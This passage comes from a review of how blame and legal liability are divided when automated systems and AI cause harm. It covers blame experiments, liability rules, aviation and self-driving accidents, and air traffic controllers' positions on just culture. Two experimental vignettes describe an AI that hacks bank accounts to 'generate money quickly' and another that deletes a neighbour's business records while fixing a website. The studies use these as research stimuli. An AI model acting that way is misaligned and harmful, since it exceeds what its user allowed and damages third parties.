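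A doctor who rejects standard advice in this vignette also gives non-standard care, so either could explain the low rating. Comparing the average ratings of doctors who gave the same treatment separates the two effects. Among the Americans in 2023, doctors scored 0.42 points higher when their treatment matched the AI's advice than when they gave the same treatment against its advice, whichever treatment it was. Giving standard care added another 0.29 points, whether the doctor followed the AI or overruled it. A doctor who rejects standard advice therefore loses both amounts. When the advice is non-standard, a doctor can only gain one by giving up the other, so the two effects nearly cancel out.

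Clinicians therefore have the most freedom to overrule an AI when it recommends something unusual, though sticking to standard care earns them no extra protection. They have the least freedom when the AI recommends the usual treatment, which is a problem for patients whom that treatment does not suit, such as the sepsis patient who has visibly had too much fluid already. Tacconelli and colleagues advise doctors who want to minimise their legal risk to overrule standard advice only if they firmly believe that another treatment would be significantly better.

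The experiments give limited reason to worry about the penalty. It fell from 1.90 points in the 2020 experiment to 0.71 in 2023, and even the lowest average in the later experiment was above the scale's midpoint. The patient was also harmed in every version, whereas a doctor who correctly overrules bad advice may prevent the harm and never face a lawsuit. Tobia and colleagues say that a large enough risk to the patient should outweigh the legal incentive.

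Neither experiment had a version without an AI, so they can't show whether introducing one makes doctors more or less likely to lose a case. But if doctors respond to the incentive by agreeing with the AI more often, they will contribute less to their patients' treatment while keeping the same authority over it.

### Adding the developer to the story

In the medical experiments, the doctor was the only person participants could blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested a story with more parties. Their participants, from Britain and the United States, read about Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly". The AI hacks into hundreds of bank accounts, though no one has told it to commit a crime.

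On a blame scale from 0 to 100, 56 people gave Henry an average of 49.73 and the AI 73.75. Another 78 people read a version that included the AI's developer. They gave Henry an average of 36.42 and the developer 82.23, the highest score of the three. The AI's score did not differ significantly between the two versions.

This suggests that people blame the user less when they hear about the developer, but the evidence is weak. If mentioning the developer made no difference, a gap this large would still appear by chance in about 4 per cent of such comparisons. The two groups also came from separately recruited experiments, and the second version included other details that could affect blame. In it, the developer had not done enough security testing, which may have made Henry look better by comparison. Henry had also gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which should have made him look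 worse.

The vignette in another experiment had no developer but split the AI into two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Blame for Henry, the user, fell even further, to 28.23. People may therefore blame the user less whenever there are more parties to consider, whatever those parties did.

When Henry had explicitly ordered the AI to hack the bank, including the developer in the story did not lower his score, which was about 87 either way.

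Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI asked for money and Henry chose to hack the bank. Henry then scored 94 for blame, 20 points more than the AI had for the same choice. This is the reverse of what Franklin and colleagues found for drivers. Car crashes are usually accidents, while hacking a bank is deliberate, and people may be readier to believe that a human meant to do wrong.

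### Removing the machine from the list

Courts cannot find an AI at fault because it is not a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues tested what people do with the blame they would otherwise have given the AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases. In one, a restaurant owner asks an AI to fix a slow website, and the AI deletes a neighbour's business records from the server the owner and neighbour share.

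The jurors first divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the developer and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the comprehension checks on both cases, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI cannot bear fault and asked them to divide the fault among the other three.

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when blame shifts from the AI to the victim or the user instead of the developer. How often this happens depends on who should bear the AI's share of the blame. Three jurors initially divided the blame in the same way but then disagreed.

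| | Victim | Developer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror gave the AI's whole share to the developer, so no blame leaked. The second scaled up the other three shares in proportion, which counts as leakage only if the developer should have taken the AI's whole share. The third juror's answer counts as leakage by either method, since the developer received less blame than before.

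Blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73 per cent) if the developer should take the AI's whole share, and in 26 of 95 (27 per cent) if that share should be spread in proportion. The higher figure depends on the view that a developer should answer for everything its AI does, much as an employer answers for its staff. The lower figure is better evidence that people actively turn against the victim or the user. Even so, it may include some people who simply changed their minds, because no comparison group divided the blame twice with the AI still on the list.

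The users in these cases were private individuals. If some of the blame fell on a frontline operator, the employer would normally pay the compensation, though the operator could still lose their job or licence.

### Who pays when blame moves

A victim's compensation can depend heavily on how a jury divides the fault. Suppose someone loses $100,000, and a jury puts 10 per cent of the fault on the victim, 20 per cent on the developer and 70 per cent on the user, who has no money. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the victim gets $20,000 from the developer. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the defendants' combined share from any one of them. The developer then has to pay $90,000, and bears the loss if the user cannot reimburse it.

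Nguyen and colleagues want American law to apply joint and several liability to anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. This would protect victims when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victims themselves, because their share of the fault would still reduce their compensation. In 23 of the 97 answers, blame shifted only to the victim.

One risk of such a rule is that sympathetic jurors might invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. To test this, the researchers taught some jurors a rule under which a small change in fault can greatly change what the victim receives, and showed them the sums as they entered their percentages. Only 10 of 258 answers moved across a point where the rule takes effect, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had learned only proportionate rules. One juror reduced a victim's fault from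 50 to 49 per cent, just enough to save the claim, and gave the same reasons as before.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these experiments comes from the person's role in the story. The drivers were supposed to watch the machine, and participants blamed them heavily when they failed to. Henry had no such duty in the original version, and participants blamed the AI more than him. Frontline operators are more like the drivers, since their employers often pay them to supervise the machine.

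The way researchers ask about blame also matters. Carro and Lagnado's participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame everyone heavily or nobody at all. Nguyen and colleagues had their jurors divide a fixed total of blame, so assigning less to the AI meant assigning more to someone else.

None of these vignette studies asked participants to judge an operating organisation separately from the developer. The drivers were not at work, the users had no employer, and participants in the medical studies did not rate the hospital that had introduced the program. This is a serious omission because the employer decides so much. If people blame the user less when a story includes more parties, they might also blame a controller or a nurse less when the story includes their employer.

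### Juries, managers and prosecutors

Awad and Levine think that vignettes are a reasonable guide to how people judge others, because research has found that responses to invented and real situations differ more when people predict their own behaviour than when they judge others. But participants were told facts that would be disputed in court. They knew that Robyn was daydreaming, whereas a real jury might have only Robyn's word for it. Jurors also hear experts from both sides and reach a verdict together, while these participants read a few paragraphs and answered alone.

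Research suggests that real juries may behave differently from mock jurors. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Best and Donohue of American states where victims who are mostly at fault get no compensation. Juries there were less likely to put more than half of the fault on the victim than juries in other states. The states may differ in other ways, but real jurors may pay more attention to the consequences than the mock jurors did. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, though lawyers' guesses about what one would decide affect the settlements.

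The experiments are an even poorer guide to what managers will do. A manager knows the workplace and the people in it, but may also have chosen the machine and, unlike participants in an online survey, can protect that choice by blaming the operator. The closest evidence is the handful of ratings from the dairy.

Prosecutors decide whether to charge a particular person with a crime, not how to divide blame among everyone involved. They need enough evidence to prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt. A prosecutor may think a company is more to blame than its employee but charge only the employee, because that case is easier to prove.

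## Accident investigations and court cases

Accident reports and court judgments concern real people, unlike the vignettes, and record who paid and who went on trial. Aviation has the longest record. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) traced American autopilots from their invention to modern airliners and found that legal responsibility stayed with the pilot even as control of the aircraft passed to the autopilot.

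### Autopilots in court

Lawrence Sperry's autopilot first flew successfully in 1913. It sensed the aircraft's position with a gyroscope and used a motor to move the control surfaces. By 1947 a US military aircraft could fly from Newfoundland to England and land using a program stored on punched cards. Most of the crew read or played cards during the flight. Newspapers described such machines as replacements for pilots, so one might have expected courts to hold the makers responsible after an accident.

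A US federal regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft and gives that pilot final authority over it. Courts have mostly upheld this, whether the pilot used the autopilot, misused it or left it off. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small aircraft crashed in the turbulence behind a large jet. The plaintiff blamed the air traffic controllers, but the court blamed the pilot, partly for not switching on an autopilot that would have corrected for the turbulence. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), an airliner had flown into a mountain, perhaps because the crew had knocked an unguarded switch. The autopilot's maker escaped liability because its manual warned that this could happen.

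Aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that plaintiffs very rarely win against autopilot makers. A crash usually destroys any evidence that the autopilot malfunctioned. *Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft* was an exception, in which an appeal court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer because there was good evidence of a malfunction.

Airlines were the usual defendants in the early cases, so "the pilot" in this history often means the airline. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), a faulty autopilot caused a sudden manoeuvre that injured a passenger. The appeal court ruled that the airline had to prove the cause was unknown and unpreventable. The cases are therefore better evidence that developers escaped liability than that pilots personally paid.

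The rules for certifying autopilots also protect developers. US guidance for smaller aircraft assumes that a pilot who recognises a malfunction will start to correct it within three seconds in climb, cruise or descent, and within one second during manoeuvres and approach. The autopilot passes if the aircraft stays safe when the pilot reacts within those times. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported them.

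### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) drew the idea of the moral crumple zone from this history in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver. The term covers more than scapegoating, because this can happen without anyone intending it. For example, if an autopilot counts as working whenever it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned after a failed handover.

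One of her two main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another reading. They wrongly concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers reported "human error". A presidential commission found serious faults in the plant's design and management, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without the human failures.

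The other case is Air France Flight 447. Elish chose both cases because they were well known and showed the pattern clearly, and she did not try to add to what investigators had found. She also limited her argument to how people, mainly Americans, perceive blame, and did not address legal liability.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. When technicians typed certain commands too quickly, a software error made the machine deliver a dose while indicating that it had not. The press and the lawsuits blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish suggests that this was because the technicians could have learned of the fault only from patients' complaints of pain, and because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Operators are more likely to be blamed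 when an accident is sudden and famous, and when someone has visibly done the wrong thing.

A handful of chosen accidents cannot show how often operators take unfair blame, because anyone looking for cases of unfair or deserved blame will find some. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to Chernobyl and the Uber crash in Arizona, but those are also famous accidents. Measuring how often it happens would require a sample of all accidents of some kind, including obscure ones, and a judgement about how much control each operator had. Accident statistics do not provide this. US investigators attributed most airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 to crew error, but that label does not show whether the crew could realistically have done better.

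*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) suggests much the same test as Matthias for whether blame is fair in an individual case, based on what the operator knew and could have done. The answers differ across the five cases below.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, managed that airspace from Zurich. One controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert, and controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach Zurich by telephone.

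BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the last minute.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | The collision avoidance systems on both aircraft issue a traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev's crew begins to descend. At the same moment its system advises a climb, and the Boeing's advises a descent |
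| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports that it is descending on an advisory |
| 21:35:24 | The Tupolev's system advises a steeper climb |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

Until 21:34:56, the controller had authority over both aircraft. After that, the Tupolev's crew had two opposite instructions. The copilot said the system was advising a climb, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The rules did not make clear which instruction took priority. According to the German broadcaster DW, European officials insisted that pilots had to follow the system, while Russian officials said their pilots were expected to consider both instructions and decide for themselves.

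The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the advisory. It also found underlying causes: the rules and manuals for collision avoidance were incomplete and partly contradictory, and Skyguide's management had for years tolerated having only one controller on duty at quiet times of night. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Skyguide was the most widely criticised party and accepted that it had not been running its training and safety management properly.

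The investigators wanted pilots to follow the advisory over the controller's instruction, and international rules now require this. Engineers also revised the software so that it is better at reversing its advisories when one aircraft does the opposite of what the system expects. But pilots do not always follow the advisory. The Swiss Accident Investigation Board's *Final Report no. 2165* describes a near-collision in June 2011 in which two aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. One crew had followed the advisories at first, then obeyed the controller.

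Responsibility for the Überlingen collision was spread across three countries. The controller never stood trial. A man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision stabbed him to death in February 2004, three months before the BFU published its report. Swiss prosecutors later charged eight Skyguide employees. *The Überlingen Case* (Starrantino and Finocchiaro, 2012) reports that in 2007 a district court gave three managers suspended one-year sentences and a fourth employee a suspended fine, and acquitted the other four. The judges held that those convicted could have corrected known safety problems but did not. This is the reverse of a moral crumple zone, but the controller was dead, so nobody knows whether the court would have convicted him too.

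Skyguide compensated the victims' families, and Switzerland's highest court rejected an appeal by 51 relatives seeking more compensation, Swissinfo reported. In a case brought by the Tupolev's airline, a German court ruled in 2006 that Germany was liable because it had never validly transferred control of its airspace to a Swiss company. The court also held that Germany could not pass the liability on to Skyguide, according to Business Recorder. Germany appealed, and the two sides settled before the higher court ruled.

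The relatives of 30 victims sued Honeywell and ACSS, the American makers of the collision avoidance system, in Barcelona, where the Tupolev had been heading. They alleged that the system had failed to reverse its advisories when the Tupolev descended, that the makers had not corrected a known weakness in the software, and that the pilot's manual did not make clear that an advisory takes priority over a controller's instruction.

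The trial court accepted only the complaint about the manual and awarded about $10.5 million. In 2012 the appeal court accepted all three complaints, held the makers solely liable and raised the total to $66.5 million. Rodríguez Fernández (2015), in *La responsabilidad internacional del fabricante por productos*, explains that Spain's Supreme Court accepted the complaints about the missing reversal and the poor manual, but not the one about the software. The makers could sell only a design approved by the American regulator, which had not yet approved the correction. Responsibility for the delay therefore traced back to the regulator, which was not a defendant.

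The Supreme Court also held in the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 649/2014, de 13 de enero de 2015* (2015) that Swiss air traffic control had contributed to the collision. This finding halved the awards against ACSS but not those against Honeywell, because the court applied the law of the state where each company had its head office. In Arizona, where ACSS was based, a defendant pays only for its own share of the harm. In New Jersey, where Honeywell was based, the court could not assign a share to someone outside the lawsuit.

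### Air France 447, 2009

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched out of the mode that prevents pilots from stalling the aircraft. The captain was resting, so the two copilots suddenly had full authority over the aircraft.

One of the pilots pulled the nose up. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the remedy is to lower the nose. As Elish describes, the angle eventually reached 41 degrees, which the computer treated as an invalid reading, so the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The two control sticks were not linked, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes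 and twenty seconds after the probes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in 2012 that the ice had started the sequence of events and the crew's responses had led to the crash. It also criticised the warnings and the training. American news coverage focused on the pilots. A typical story mentioned only further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the probes, though not yet on this aircraft.

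This is a less clear example of a moral crumple zone than Elish suggests. The pilots had several minutes, and more than a minute after the autopilot disconnected they were still above 30,000 feet and recovery was still possible. They lacked the skill to do it. The BEA found that they had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude. Under the consistency rule, ability includes skill, so much of the responsibility belongs to the airline that trained them and the regulator that accepted the training.

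The pilots of Air France Flight 447 died in the crash, and Air France and Airbus stood trial for involuntary manslaughter. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted both companies. It found that they had been negligent, but it could not establish with certainty that their negligence had caused the crash. The prosecution appealed, and at a second trial in late 2025 it asked for convictions. The maximum fine was €225,000 for each company, which is very little for companies of their size.

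### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. A program called MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, and if a pilot counteracted it with the switches on the control column, it could start again five seconds later. Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. MCAS belongs near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation, since it acted without asking the crew or telling them.

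On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 soon after take-off from Jakarta. The captain brought the nose back up more than twenty times, then handed control to the first officer, who could not keep the nose up. All 189 people on board died. The day before, another crew had survived the same fault on the same aircraft after an extra pilot in the cockpit suggested cutting power to the motor that moves the tail.

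Boeing then told airlines what MCAS could do and reminded them of the switches that cut power to its motor. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used those switches, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. Both crews had formal authority over MCAS throughout because they could switch off its motor, but the first crew did not know that it existed, and the second knew but could not recover in time.

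Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. They included Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react and its reliance on a single sensor, but also a badly repaired sensor and the crew's performance. Ethiopia's investigators concentrated on MCAS in their report on the Ethiopian Airlines crash. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS was central, but objected that the report included too little about how the crew had handled the aircraft.

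The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. The FAA has long delegated work in this way because manufacturers have more engineers who know the aircraft. In 2020 a US House committee found that this delegation had created conflicts of interest and that FAA officials had lacked important information. For example, during development Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and some of the officials responsible did not know. Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. Congress responded with a law that gave the FAA more control over manufacturers' employees who act for it and required manufacturers to disclose systems like MCAS.

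In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. Most of the rest went to airlines, and $500 million went to the victims' families. After the government decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, the company accepted a new one worth $1.1 billion, and a judge reluctantly dismissed the charge in November 2025. Boeing also accepted liability for compensating the families of those who died in Ethiopia. The only person to stand trial was Mark Forkner, a technical pilot who had dealt with the FAA over training. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Blame within a company can evidently fall on an employee well below the executives who set the schedule and the budget.

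### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

Uber's self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argued that the safety driver deserved some blame only if she could have braked in time. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) established much of what is needed to decide whether she could have.

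The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her direction of travel each time the classification changed. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing. The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, got an audible alert 0.2 seconds before the impact.

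The software had control until then, and Vasquez had the authority to take over at any time. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and that Vasquez had been looking down at a phone. The police concluded that she had been watching a television programme. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to it and was looking at work messages on another phone. On either account she could have acted differently, so some blame seems fair.

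Uber had nevertheless made Vasquez's inattention more likely and more dangerous. Some months before the crash, it had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. Its managers could check footage of drivers at work, but rarely did. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. *What's my role?* (2024), which maps who was responsible for what in the crash, cites evidence that Uber's staff felt discouraged from raising safety concerns and feared for the future of the project. It suggests that the company's poor risk analysis may therefore not have been fully voluntary. Such pressure might excuse an engineer, but it is a weak excuse for Uber, which created it.

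The consequences for Uber and Vasquez were unequal. Within days, Tempe's police chief told a newspaper that Uber was probably not at fault. Uber soon settled privately with members of Herzberg's family, and in 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging it with a crime. Arizona suspended Uber's permission to test on its roads. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. An essay on Predictive Analytics World discusses whether it was right for her alone to answer for the crash. Of the five cases, this one fits Elish's idea best, because her failing was one of many but the only one that led to a criminal conviction.

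### Benavides v. Tesla, 2025

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. Autopilot is a level 2 system, so McGee was supposed to supervise it constantly. He also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

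McGee settled separately with the plaintiffs, and Tesla went to trial. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla, and valued the harm at about $129 million. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla therefore owes about $243 million, roughly three quarters of the total award, although the jury assigned it only a third of the responsibility.

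In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement (Electrek, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In November it was still asking that court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

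The victims' side replies that Tesla had misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was, according to *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026). If so, Tesla helped cause the inattention it now blames on him. Tesla's warnings that drivers must stay alert are evidence against this claim, but the jury could weigh them against public statements by the company and Elon Musk.

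The punitive damages may be easier to challenge than the finding of fault. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for them because the jury held McGee mainly responsible. But punitive damages depend on how badly a party behaved, and a party with a third of the fault can still have behaved very badly. The foundation's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, does address the company's conduct. Florida's attorney general, supported by Alabama's and Georgia's, wants the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall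 to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

### What investigators recommend and what courts decide

Accident investigators and courts can examine the same events and reach different conclusions without either being wrong. Under German law, as under the international rules on air accidents, investigators' sole aim is to prevent future accidents, and they may not assign blame. They can name every cause they find without dividing responsibility among the causes. A court has to decide whether a particular defendant broke a legal duty, and often what percentage of the harm that defendant should pay for.

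| Accident | What investigators wanted changed | What courts and settlements produced |
|---|---|---|
| Überlingen | 19 recommendations, 11 of them about weaknesses in Skyguide's organisation | Suspended penalties for four Skyguide employees; compensation from Skyguide and the system's makers |
| Air France 447 | Training in manual flying at high altitude; a review of stall warnings | Acquittal of Air France and Airbus in 2023, followed by an appeal |
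| 737 MAX | Tests of how pilots respond to several alarms at once, in place of assumptions | Billions of dollars from Boeing; acquittal of one technical pilot |
| Tempe | Official review of companies' safety plans before they test on public roads | Probation for the safety driver; a private settlement by Uber |
| Key Largo | After an earlier Tesla crash, limits on where such systems work and better monitoring of drivers | A $243 million verdict against Tesla, under appeal |

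Investigators depend on people telling them the truth, and staff who expect to be prosecuted may say less. Yet accident investigations and court cases are not fully separate. Swiss prosecutors opened their investigation of Skyguide after the BFU published its report, and the courts in Barcelona relied on the same report. American law is stricter and bars the NTSB's reports from lawsuits for damages, though lawyers can use the facts the agency's staff collect.

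Investigators cannot compel anyone to follow their recommendations. The NTSB made recommendations on driver assistance in 2017, nineteen months before the crash in Key Largo, and Tesla did not adopt them. A large verdict is harder to ignore. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers told the Eleventh Circuit that such verdicts encourage companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). The lawyers have an interest in this view, but it is plausible where a fix costs much less than the damages. However, a verdict does not specify the fix, and other companies may learn nothing from a private settlement like Uber's.

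### Whether blame is moving towards developers

Boeing and Tesla have had to pay, or face paying, far more than the autopilot makers in Elish and Hwang's history. But the Boeing case is weak evidence that the law has changed. The 737 MAX had a hidden program that repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one bad sensor. That is closer to the Therac-25 than to an ordinary handover, and product liability law has long covered dangerous defects and missing warnings. The makers of the collision avoidance system lost in court in Spain for similar reasons before the 737 MAX entered service.

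The Tesla verdict is more significant because the jury held the developer partly responsible for how McGee used its system, even though he was plainly careless. In two earlier trials, in 2023, California juries cleared Tesla over crashes that plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot. If the Eleventh Circuit upholds the Florida verdict, plaintiffs in the dozens of similar cases that Electrek reports will be in a stronger position, and Tesla will have more reason to settle. If it reverses the verdict, the earlier pattern of Tesla winning at trial will look more likely to last. One verdict is also weak evidence of what other juries will decide, and because settlements are usually secret, nobody can count how often developers pay.

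A developer may pay most of the money and still be assigned less of the blame, as in Miami, where the jury gave McGee twice as much of the fault as Tesla. In criminal cases, frontline operators are still easier to prosecute than companies or their managers. Vasquez was one such operator, and another was a California driver who received probation for vehicular manslaughter in 2023 after his Tesla, with Autopilot on, ran a red light and killed two people. Tesla faced no charge over that crash. Prosecutors can convict managers, as the Skyguide case shows, but they need evidence that particular managers knew about a danger and could have removed it, and that evidence is usually in the company's own files.

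## What frontline staff and their organisations report

Many controllers, pilots and doctors expect to take the blame if an automated system they work with causes harm, though few ever stand trial. That expectation can change how they use the system and whether they report its mistakes. Air traffic controllers have set out their position in detail through the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), which represents professionals in more than 130 countries. Its members' jobs and legal risk depend on how much authority they keep, so its papers are better evidence of what controllers want and fear than of how courts treat them.

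### What controllers want

IFATCA's *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025), a working paper for its annual conference, lists the federation's policies on AI. Under these policies, AI systems should support controllers' decisions, not replace them, and controllers should still be able to manage their airspace safely if the tools fail. The policies also call for a controller's responsibility to fall as automation increases and the ability to intervene shrinks. One passage in the paper has responsibility falling as the ability to intervene grows, but this is clearly a mistake in the wording.

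In older policies on particular situations, IFATCA holds that controllers should not be liable for incidents caused by inaccurate data they could not check. It also holds that they should not be liable if an automated system's resolution advisory leads to a loss of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. These policies are not law, and the federation accepts that each state's legal system decides who is responsible.

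Two of the policies on AI are hard to combine. If controllers always make the decision, an employer or a court can argue that they remain fully responsible for it. Reducing their responsibility is easier to justify if the machine decides, but IFATCA opposes letting it decide. The consistency rule may resolve this conflict, because it also limits the responsibility of controllers who have the authority to decide but lack the time or information to judge the machine's advice.

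IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026) holds that controllers cannot reasonably be fully accountable for errors that come from opaque automation whose design and testing they could not influence. It says responsibility should follow actual control and knowledge, and be spread across designers, manufacturers, regulators, employers and controllers. *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (De Vos, 2026) summarises a similar position from pilots' associations. In a joint paper, the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations argue that people who answer for the outcome must understand the system and have a matching degree of control over it.

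### When a controller rejects the advice

The 2025 paper describes a case that the federation's policies do not cover. A controller is convinced that a system's non-mandatory advice is wrong and ignores it, and a loss of separation follows. IFATCA expects that the controller would almost certainly be held liable.

The federation cites no court case, so this is a prediction, though a plausible one given how participants in the malpractice experiments judged doctors who rejected standard advice. But a loss of separation does not prove that the controller chose badly. The advice might have brought the aircraft even closer together, and to find out, investigators would have to work out what would have happened if the controller had followed it.

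Incident reports give a distorted picture of decisions to reject a system's advice. Suppose a controller rejects the advice 100 times and is right 95 times. Those 95 decisions leave nothing to investigate. If the other five lead to incidents, an investigator who looks only at incidents will conclude that rejecting the advice always ends badly. An employer could correct this by also recording the times a controller rejected bad advice and nothing went wrong.

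A controller who follows the advice can also be blamed. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024), a paper from EUROCONTROL, describes a "double bind" in which a pilot can be blamed both for ignoring good advice and for following bad advice. According to the paper, certification is likely to make this worse, because once a regulator has approved a system as fit for its purpose, people will tend to assume that any failure was the user's fault.

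These conclusions are informed guesses by three experts, who used a safety culture questionnaire to think through future systems. They expect worried staff to avoid the system or to agree with it whenever the situation is unclear. Staff who always agreed in unclear situations would contribute least when a second opinion would be most useful.

### Just culture and the honest mistake

Aviation deals with mistakes through a policy called just culture. As EU law defines it, organisations do not punish staff for actions, omissions or decisions that are in keeping with their experience and training, but they do not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The policy is meant to encourage people to report mistakes, so that others can learn from them before someone is hurt.

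Automation makes it riskier for staff to report incidents honestly. A controller might write, "I thought the system could be right, but I trusted my own experience." A safety department needs to know this, but the statement could be damaging in court. The EUROCONTROL paper warns that staff may stop reporting incidents or leave out their reasoning. The employer would then have trouble finding out when its system gives bad advice.

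The definition also depends on training. In *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Baumgartner and Malakis, both air traffic controllers, point out that controllers receive no formal training in machine learning or its limits. It is hard to blame controllers for misjudging a system they were not trained to assess. Baumgartner and Malakis conclude that the burden shifts to the employer, which has to provide the training.

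A short course on neural networks could shift the burden back to controllers, because their employer could later claim they were trained even if they still could not tell good advice from bad. IFATCA adds that controllers do not want to learn how to program the machine. Teaching them when its advice is unreliable and letting them practise spotting errors would be more useful.

Whether trusting or distrusting a machine counts as an honest mistake depends on the circumstances:

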